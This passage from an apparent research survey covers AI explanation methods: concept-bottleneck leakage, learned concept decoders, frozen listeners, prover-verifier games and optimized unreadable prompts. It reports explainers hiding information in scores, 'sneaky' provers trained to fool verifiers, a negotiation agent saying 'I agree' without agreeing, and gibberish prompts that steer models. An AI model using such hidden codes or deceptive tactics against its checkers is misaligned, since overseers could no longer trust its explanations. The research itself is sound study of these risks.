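The agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one question per attribute and one answer per value. Instead, the questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer used its two replies together to pick out one of 16 combinations, so the second reply could not be interpreted without the first. The symbols settled into stable meanings only with four answer symbols and no memory. "Y" then asked for the shape and "X" for the colour, and the reply "1" meant a triangle after "Y" and blue after "X".

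Kottur and colleagues removed the memory and cut the vocabulary in the same step, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. The final language is regular, but it is still a code that a person would need the right dictionary to read. The three question symbols could swap roles, and so could the four replies to each question, which gives 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 equally regular languages with the same reward.

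### Concepts with labelled examples

A concept bottleneck model uses a vocabulary that people define in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build one. People choose a list of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape for birds, and label training images with them. One network learns to turn an image into a score for each concept, and a second predicts the species from those scores alone. The first network acts as the explainer and the second as the listener, although together they make the decision instead of explaining another model's. A person who sees a wrong concept score can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

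The two networks can train in three ways. In independent training, the listener learns from the true concept labels and never sees the explainer's scores until both are finished. In sequential training, the explainer learns the concepts first and the listener then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept } j},$$

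where λ sets how much the concept labels count. Koh and colleagues tried all three on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and on knee X-rays, where the models graded arthritis from ten clinical concepts.

| Training | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong | Error in X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
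| No concept labels | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

Using concepts reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. For birds, joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy without making the concepts any less accurate. Koh and colleagues note that a joint model may change the concepts to improve its predictions. For birds they set λ, the weight on matching the concept labels, to 0.01, so the labels constrained the concepts only weakly.

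The labels may also fail to fix a word's meaning. Because the original bird annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some photographs therefore have labels for features that nobody can see in them. When a white throat is hidden, an explainer can get the label right only by inferring it from the rest of the picture, perhaps by recognising the species. "White throat" then means something closer to "a species that usually has a white throat". The problem extends well beyond one experiment, since *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on such models and found that 72 used this dataset.

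### Extra information in a graded score

Most concept bottleneck models pass on a graded score for each concept instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras in a set of images with equal numbers of each, using only the concept "striped". Every animal is striped, so accurately reporting whether an animal has stripes doesn't help identify its species. But the explainer could give tigers a score of 0.73 and zebras 0.71. Both scores mean "probably striped", yet a listener that separates them at 0.72 would classify every animal correctly.

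The concept labels barely discourage this. With the usual loss, −ln(score) for a concept that is present, a score of 0.72 for every animal costs 0.32850. The code costs

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln 0.73 + \ln 0.71\right) = 0.32860,$$

an increase of about 0.0001. In return, the loss on the species can fall from ln 2 = 0.693 almost to zero. In joint training, λ would have to be around 7,200 before this code stopped paying for itself. Training would also push both scores towards 1, but 0.99 and 0.98 would serve just as well.

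Rounding each score to yes or no before the listener sees it prevents this. The explainer now sends the same message for both animals, and the listener's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The legitimate way to recover the lost accuracy is to add a concept such as "orange", which requires someone to think of it and be willing to label the images.

### Leakage without a willing partner

Researchers call this effect concept leakage. It doesn't require joint training, although the explainer in the example does adapt its scores to help the listener. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two concepts, "this digit is a 4" and "this digit is a 5", using images that contained no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The correct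 answer for both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The explainer was never trained on the odd-or-even task. Its scores still leaked information because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances, so the listener only had to learn the pattern. Training the explainer separately therefore removes its incentive to build a code, but a listener can still extract information from the scores that their names don't cover.

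A second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is 75%. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. On AUC, a measure of how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones, it reached 0.999, against 0.875 for a network given the true concepts. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance. When the researchers added an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, the slot didn't reliably learn it.

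Rounding helps, but studies disagree on how much. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that graded scores gave high accuracy on datasets whose concepts contained no information about the label, and that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as expected. Mahinpei and colleagues tested meaningless concepts, each defined by a random plane that divided the set of digit images in two. With 100 of these concepts, a network distinguished odd digits from even ones with 92.39% accuracy using graded scores and 78.27% using yes-or-no values. The researchers conclude that yes-or-no concepts can leak too.

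Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that a model with independent training and yes-or-no concepts has no leakage by definition. The disagreement is largely about what "leakage" means. Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true concept values contain, and the true side of a random plane does contain some information about the digit. A person who reads 100 correct answers may still have no idea why together they indicate an even number.

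An explainer limited to yes-or-no answers could also encode information in which answers it gets wrong. An error rate of 3.4% over 112 bird concepts comes to about four wrong answers per photograph. There are 6.2 million ways to choose four concepts out of 112, so the choice can carry more than 22 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. High concept accuracy therefore can't rule out such a code, though no experiment described here found one, and an explainer trained without the listener would not be rewarded for developing one.

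### Measuring what leaks

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the simplest measure of leakage: the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. By this measure, the model with the missing third number leaks at least 15 points. But a model that predicts its concepts badly could leak a lot and still score zero, because its overall accuracy could stay below that maximum.

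*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts whose true values correlate most weakly with the label and tests whether the model's scores for them predict the label better than the true values do. In the paper's illustration, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

Parisini and colleagues measure each concept separately. If *c* is the true value of a concept, *ĉ* the model's score and *y* the label, the concepts-task leakage is

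$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where *I* is the information that one quantity gives about another and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label. For the tigers and zebras, the true value of "striped" gives no information about the species and the score gives all of it, so CTL is 1, the maximum. After rounding it is 0. A companion measure tracks what each concept's score reveals about the other concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information theory, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

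Accuracy is a poor guide to whether words keep their meaning. On a synthetic dataset, Parisini and colleagues trained one model that passed probabilities to its listener and another that passed the raw scores behind them, which have no upper or lower limit. The first model got 99.3% of concepts and 99.0% of labels right, and the second got 99.5% and 99.1%. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model's label accuracy did not drop. The second model's fell to 30 points below what a listener of the same kind could achieve with true concepts, so its listener had relied on information in the scores other than the concepts.

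Across eight datasets, CTL correlated with this kind of loss, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and that measure also indicated leakage in yes-or-no models that had none. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a repair that penalises excess information during training. It reports less leakage on three datasets, but relies on the Oracle Impurity Score and a related score that Parisini and colleagues found even less reliable.

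### What happens to things the vocabulary lacks

Leakage is worst when the concept list has gaps. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the listener was too simple to combine the concepts correctly, because the explainer then did some of the combining and encoded the result in its scores. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values tended to make the predictions worse.

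A designer can therefore either lose the information missing from the concept list or let the model carry it under the names of the remaining concepts. Yes-or-no concepts with independent training lose it. On the bird data, the true values of the full list identify every species, while those of the reduced list identify 83.6%. Concept embedding models can carry the extra information because they represent each concept by many numbers instead of a single score. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model about as accurate as before, so it's hard to see what the remaining concept names can have explained.

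Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this second course is often the right one. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and few people will accept a much less accurate model for the sake of a purer explanation. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that a person changes when correcting it. To encourage this, the training adds the prediction loss that remains after every concept has its true value:

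$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

Here *g* is the explainer, *f* is the listener, and *C* := *c* means that the true values replace the explainer's. With 22 bird concepts, a model that also had 500 unlabelled entries reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a non-leaky model, and its concept scores were almost as good. Corrections still improved its predictions. For each species, an average of 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted entries were also in the non-leaky model's top five, about the same overlap as between two non-leaky models from different training runs. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.01.

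The experiment is good evidence that a leaky model can remain correctable, but less convincing evidence that its predictions can be explained. Readers can learn little from the five largest weights about what 500 smaller contributions add up to, and those contributions seem to account for most of a 26-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts also gives only a partial explanation. But if the listener receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts fully determine its prediction, even if the prediction is often wrong. With the leaky model, a reader can't tell which birds it recognised by their wings and which by something without a name.

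*Concept Flow Models* (2026) addresses the same problem by replacing the single list of concepts with a hierarchy of small lists, so that each prediction uses only the concepts along its path. If image data have *d* dimensions, roughly *d* random concepts in one flat list are enough to keep the classes separable, which fits what Mahinpei and colleagues saw with their random planes. A hierarchy with *m* decision points needs roughly *m* times as many, so leakage is harder but still possible.

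### Concepts that training finds and people name later

All these models need someone to choose the concepts. Nobody has a complete list of concepts for a language model's internal states, so *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) learns the vocabulary during training. The explainer, called the encoder, holds 32,768 directions in the activation space of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token, it calculates how strongly the activation points in each direction and keeps only the 16 strongest as the active concepts. The listener, called the decoder, is a copy of the target model with a small trainable addition. It receives only the active concepts and a question about the target model.

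The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model read a passage, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts active in the preceding 16. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions, such as what the target model assumed about a user. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts can't be adapted to the answer.

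Sixteen concepts make a short list for a reader, but there are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose them from 32,768. The decoder also receives the strength of each active concept, so here too the pair can use the difference between 0.73 and 0.71 to pass information. Labels don't constrain the pair during training, because the concepts are named only afterward.

An automated pipeline names each concept. It collects the passages that activate the concept most strongly and has a language model describe what they share. A second model then tries to predict from the description where the concept will be active in new passages, and the description is scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The decoder never reads these descriptions, so each name is a guess, and the decoder may use the concept quite differently.

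Some of the guessed descriptions are odd. When a system message implied that the user was male, the descriptions of two relevant active concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The concepts may well have tracked maleness, and the decoder could have used them correctly, but someone searching the list for signs of gender might miss both. In another test, the researchers added a known idea to the target model's activations and looked up the 16 nearest concepts. For "betrayal", one of them was described as the word "functionality" or "features" in web forums.

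Vague names cause a different problem. The target model's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's explanations mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a strongly active concept had a description that covered legal contexts, which Huang and colleagues treat as independent support for the decoder's explanations. That description also covers the full stop and references to future events. Nearly every text contains full stops, so it would help to know how often the concept is active on harmless requests.

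Their case is stronger for arithmetic mistakes. The target model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The researchers gave it comparisons of this kind and asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

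A comparison with sparse autoencoders is more worrying. They also learn a large dictionary of concepts, but by reconstructing activations, without a listener. When Huang and colleagues used such a dictionary as a frozen encoder, the decoder answered questions about users poorly. Yet in the test with added ideas, the autoencoder's dictionary surfaced more directly relevant concepts by name. So although the vocabulary trained with the decoder worked better for the decoder, it was less useful to a human reader on that test. Huang and colleagues note that the concepts would be legible to people by design if the decoder were a person, but that a language model is only a very rough stand-in for one.

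The limit of 16 concepts can also lose information. On one type of prompt that tricks the target model into giving dangerous instructions, the decoder recognised the trick more than three times as often when the limit was removed, even though it had never trained without the limit. On another type, the decoder with the limit recognised 50% of cases, while every other method recognised less than 30%. Keeping more concepts active during training improved performance only slightly at most and made the concepts harder for people to interpret.

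### Concept layers built into language models

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) named the concepts before training the model. Their company, Guide Labs, built a pipeline that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. They then trained a language model, Steerling-8B, with a concept layer just before its output. Because the layer adds up the contributions of its parts, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of a given word, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

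The layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. In training runs across a thousandfold range of computation, models with the layer did slightly worse than models without it, and the gap didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the approach requires training a new model, while a Predictive Concept Decoder can examine an existing one.

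Even an exact sum can show that the "contract law" entry added 0.4 to a word's score without showing that the entry responds only to contract law. Steerling's labels also apply to whole chunks of text, so they may have some of the weakness of the species-wide bird labels. A concept can be right for the passage but unrelated to the word being scored.

Even 33,000 named concepts don't cover everything, so the model also has an unknown part for the remaining information. This is more transparent than hiding that information in the score for something else, and the developers report that larger models rely more on the named concepts and separate the two parts more cleanly. Keeping the two apart is still hard. An earlier design they describe pushes the unknown part to be orthogonal to the known concepts, which removes one kind of overlap. Mahinpei and colleagues used handwritten digits to test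 a related method that makes the concept dimensions uncorrelated. They could still predict each of three concepts from any dimension, including those that training had assigned to something else.

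## Does it help if the listener is pretrained or cannot change?

Freezing the listener helps because the private codes described so far depend on a listener that adapts to them. Pretraining the listener without freezing it only starts the pair off in ordinary English. But even with a frozen listener, the explainer can still search for odd messages that happen to produce the right answer, and researchers who have looked for such messages have found many.

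### What freezing rules out

In the permutation argument, the explainer relabels its messages with a rule σ and the listener undoes the relabelling. A frozen listener *L* can't undo anything. Relabelling a perfect code therefore leaves it perfect only if

$$L(\sigma(m)) = L(m)$$

for every message *m* in use. On film reviews this removes the swapped code, which always fails with a listener that takes the words as English. If the listener goes on learning, as in the translation game in the next section, the swapped code becomes possible again.

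The condition still lets the explainer exchange any two messages to which the listener gives the same answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token messages, and a listener that must choose between "positive" and "negative" gives one of those answers to every one of them. Training on the reward pushes the explainer towards

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \log p_L(\hat y \mid m),$$

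where *ŷ* is the target model's decision. Very few of the candidates are English sentences, and the one that moves the listener most may not be among them.

### Negotiating with a fixed partner

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, froze one of two negotiating models because updating both had moved their messages away from human language. They first collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a model to imitate these dialogues, then trained one copy against a fixed copy, using the learner's own score as the reward. They also gave the learner one round of imitation after every four reward updates, so the results can't be attributed to freezing alone.

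The learner's language stayed close to the human dialogues. Its perplexity on human messages, which measures how poorly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The table gives average scores, with the agent's first and its partner's second. The planning agents simulate several continuations of the dialogue before choosing a message.

| Agent | Against the fixed partner | Deals reached | Against people | Deals reached |
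|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training alone raised the agent's score against the fixed partner by 1.7 points and lowered it against people by 0.4. The agent with both methods scored nearly twice as high as the fixed partner, but 43% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed imitation model than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing.

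The agent developed a habit that comes close to a private code, even though its partner in training never changed. It would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" without accepting the offer, and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, these words usually came near the end, and partners seldom went on bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent used them because its simulations predicted that the partner would then accept.

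Negotiators' interests partly conflict, so hard bargaining explains some of the difference between the two sets of scores. An explainer has no reason to outbargain its listener, but like a negotiator, it has an incentive to use whatever words the listener responds to.

### Training the student before the teacher

*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) tests a frozen listener when the messages are examples instead of words. A teacher network knows a concept, such as a rectangle's position, and picks two examples, such as points inside the rectangle, from which a student network must infer the concept. If the two train jointly, the teacher could come to convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe. The researchers instead trained the student on random examples, froze it, and only then trained the teacher.

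In the first step, the student sees only points inside the rectangle, so it learns to guess rectangles that contain all the points. The teacher then does best by giving two opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. REAL-X uses the same idea by training its predictor, the listener, on random selections rather than ones chosen to send a message.

In another task, the images varied in size, colour, shape and border. An intuitive way to teach "red" is to show two images that have only redness in common. The teacher with a frozen student chose such pairs 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random pairs and 0% for a jointly trained teacher. When the task used animal categories arranged in a hierarchy, the teacher with a frozen student followed the intuitive strategy every time, while the jointly trained teacher never followed it more than 20% of the time.

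Milli and colleagues also tried training the student on random examples before training both networks jointly. The result was no more interpretable than that of joint training from the start. So in this experiment, pretraining helped only when the researchers also froze the student.

The benefit to people was smaller. Eighty people saw two images for each concept and sorted four new ones. Those who saw the teacher's examples were right 76% of the time, and those who saw random examples 71%. In a harder test with 60 people, each concept was a set of lines clustered around two typical lengths. People identified the right concept 18% of the time with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Many apparently assumed a single typical length and concluded that lines between the two examples belonged to the concept. The student had trained on concepts with two typical lengths, so the teacher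 never had to show that there were two. Neither test included a jointly trained teacher, so they don't show how much of the gain came from freezing.

### Solutions for a weaker model to check

A frozen listener remains vulnerable to any odd message that fools it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) address this by deliberately searching for such messages. A strong language model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a weaker one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The researchers keep the verifier fixed while the prover trains, but between rounds they retrain the verifier from its original weights on solutions from earlier provers.

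The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful solution should be correct and convincing, and a sneaky one incorrect and convincing. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch. Let *s* be 1 if the solution suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

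A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next verifier, so the same trick should stop working. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors, and its errors became subtler.

The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. When the prover had trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. Under a 45-second limit, both length and obscurity make a solution harder to judge, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the errors.

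The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before reward training, but its accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% with the method and 80% with training for correctness alone, a gap of 20 percentage points. This loss is usually called the legibility tax.

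Unlike a permanently frozen listener, a retrained verifier also risks learning to judge solutions by their format instead of checking the maths. This can happen if helpful solutions are mostly correct and have one format, while sneaky ones are mostly wrong and have another. Late in the first round, a very small model could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly, but by the last round its accuracy was close to chance. With a different reward that put correctness before persuasion, the two kinds stayed easy to distinguish, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

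Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover in two. They train a solver only for correctness, and a separate translator rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary way reached 22.3%. The ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

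They call their translator faithful because it gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. But a clean proof can reach the solver's answer without following the steps the solver took. Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction for their own method, in which a legible solution lets a reader check the answer regardless of how the prover reached it. Their method also needs the correct answers for training. To reward a true explanation of a target model, researchers would need to know the real reasons for its decisions, which the explainer is supposed to supply.

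### Messages that work but make no sense

A frozen listener does not guarantee readable messages. The clearest evidence comes from research on prompts, the text put before a language model's input. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for frozen models, and rewarded it according to how well the frozen model then did its task. On seven text-classification datasets, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, against 68.6% for prompts written by people. Many of the network's prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which was used to change the sentiment of a sentence.

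The researchers could make the prompts more fluent by restricting which tokens the network could choose. Perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, and the prompts became more like "I love my life (", but the score for preserving the original sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The prompts that worked best on the frozen model were not English, even though the model had learned English.

A classification prompt is a limited comparison for an explanation, because the same prompt serves every input. It conveys a task, not a particular decision. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied a closer case, in which each unreadable prompt *p* stands in for one ordinary prompt *p\**. The search lowers

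$$d(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big],$$

where the *dᵢ* are continuations that the model wrote after the ordinary prompt. A value of zero means that the two prompts have the same effect. In one result, a sentence about Tom playing in the grass became a string that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". Removing its final full stop changed the model's behaviour far more than removing any other token. Across the models studied, the most influential tokens were mainly nouns and punctuation, and the prompts used words that were rare in the training data.

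Even readable prompts can work for reasons unrelated to their apparent subject. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for natural-language prompts about style, persona or ritual, and rejected any that contained words from a list of task-related terms. On the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimizes prompts for the task. The two methods' scores were closer on three smaller models.

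Part of this result may have an ordinary explanation. A single prompt shared by all seven benchmarks did just as well on the largest model, so the prompts may have changed how the model answers in general without conveying anything about a task. And to make models choose the first option, the researchers searched among prompts with themes of primacy, which relate to being first. Still, these prompts had a stronger effect than a direct command to pick the first answer, which a reader would not have predicted from the meaning of the words alone.

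### Codes that other machines can read

Such messages often work on models other than the frozen one they were optimized for, so a second listener may not expose them. Deng and colleagues found that prompts optimized for RoBERTa-base classified film reviews with 88.2% accuracy on that model and 89.9% on the larger RoBERTa-large. Prompts also transferred between RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are trained in different ways. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) took 100 unreadable prompts optimized on the model Vicuna and tested them on other open and commercial models. With GPT-4 as the judge, over half of the prompts received the top rating for response quality on every model except Claude 3 Haiku.

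Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, went further and encoded facts. They shuffled the words of a passage about an invented person or company and inserted special characters. They then changed one token at a time to make two small models more likely to reconstruct the original. Models that had no part in the search read the resulting string and answered questions about it.

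| Listener | Original text | Shuffled words | Searched string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% |

The search added 20 to 34 points over shuffling, and the gains also appeared in models from three other families. On simple maths problems, where the relations between words matter more, accuracy averaged 54% across five such models, compared with 88% with the original text.

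A patient reader could probably recover part of a passage from these strings, because some of the original words survive. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. Similarly, *Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that nonsense prompts rely on associations the models have already learned. For example, they include "wiki" to produce Wikipedia text. Models trained on similar data probably share many of these associations, including ones that people don't have or would never notice.

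A transfer test is therefore more informative when the new machine listener fails than when it succeeds. If it can't decode a message that the original listener can, the message probably relies on a code or on the original listener's quirks. If it succeeds, the message may be good English or a code that many machines can read. Using several frozen listeners during training would remove codes that only one of them understands, but codes that many models can read could remain. Duan and colleagues searched for strings using two models at once, and the strings still worked on others.

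### Fixed simulators for neuron descriptions

Fixed listeners are already common in interpretability. The pipeline that names and scores concepts for Predictive Concept Decoders resembles OpenAI's 2023 method for describing single neurons. In that method, GPT-4 wrote each neuron's description from five excerpts and also served as the simulator, the fixed model that predicts the neuron's activity from the description alone (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026). *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

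Neither model trains on these scores, so the explainer isn't rewarded for finding strange descriptions. But *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding a model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict that behaviour. An explainer trained this way would, like the prompt-writing networks, be rewarded for any text that improves the simulator's predictions.

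A good score may also depend on something other than the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a scorer sees text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the stored data for 500 features of GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the positive examples activated most strongly on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was 97.9% accurate, with positive and negative examples weighted equally, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the descriptions.

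The stored data didn't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks on negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy falls to 88.0% and its lead is no longer statistically clear. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on their positions, and it reached 96.9%. On OpenAI's benchmark, a rule that used only the order of the text sequences scored 0.227, against 0.160 for the GPT-4 simulator.

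These results show that the tests allow shortcuts, but they don't show that the fixed scorers took them. In the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely chose that answer. A small scorer trained on the stored examples does seem to have taken shortcuts. It lost 63% of its score on text cut at random points, and the same network trained without any descriptions still reached 83% of the scorer's score on held-out examples. Freezing has a clear advantage here, because a listener that never trains on the test's examples cannot learn their accidental patterns.

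Replacing each description with one from another feature tests whether the listener uses the descriptions. On text cut at random points, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones, so it was using them. It is less certain that people would use them in the same way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.60 between simulation scores and human ratings, so one kind of listener still rates many descriptions much higher than the other does.

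### How capable should the listener be?

A frozen listener can't learn a new distinction, so the explainer can convey only what the listener already understands. Suppose a target model recognises faces by a combination of features for which English has no name. An explainer and listener trained together could invent a word for the combination, but other people wouldn't understand it. With a frozen listener, the explainer has to describe the combination in existing words, and much of it may be lost. Kirchner and colleagues use faces as an example of something people judge easily but struggle to justify in language.

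The explainer also adapts to the listener's mistakes. If a frozen listener ignores the word "not", it will read "not bad" as negative. An explainer trained with it will learn to describe a lukewarm review as "great", because the listener then answers correctly, but a person reading that explanation would think the review was more positive than it is.

A more capable listener makes fewer such mistakes and is harder to exploit. In the prover-verifier experiments, when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the separately trained attackers fooled it after the first round of training, within the 8,000 steps allowed. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and one solution from that experiment repeated phrases about "useful concepts"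 and gave the age of a girl's father as 385 dollars.

But a capable listener may also understand messages that a person can't. In the experiment with shuffled words, Llama-3-70B answered 73% of the questions correctly, while the 8B version answered 29% correctly. Training an explainer against the larger model would therefore put less pressure on it to keep its words in order. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Description scores have the same problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* reports that the same descriptions scored higher on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator than with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a score partly reflects how much the simulator can infer beyond what the description says.

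The best listener for this purpose would be hard to fool but would still struggle to follow a badly written argument. Kirchner and colleagues came closest with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power and were trained against a sneaky prover. They tested this on one set of easy maths problems and varied the verifier's size relative to the prover's. If a suitable verifier works because its limits resemble those of a hurried person, its size should depend on the person and the task, and should not grow just because the prover does.

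## Does training towards natural language preserve meaning or only style?

Training towards natural language reliably preserves style, but it preserves meaning only if something in the training also links each message to what it describes. A language model can score whether "The music is slow" is good English, but not whether it is true of the music. These methods constrain the explainer's wording but let the listener keep learning, so fluent sentences can acquire meanings that only the two of them share.

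### Two ways to reward ordinary English

The simpler method adds a reward for text that a separate language model finds probable. If *r*(*m*) is the reward for the listener's success with message *m*, the explainer maximises

$$R(m) = r(m) + \beta \log p_{\text{LM}}(m),$$

where β sets how much fluency counts.

The other method is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the explainer π with a reference model π₀, usually a copy of the explainer from before reward training. The explainer maximises

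$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(m)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}\right].$$

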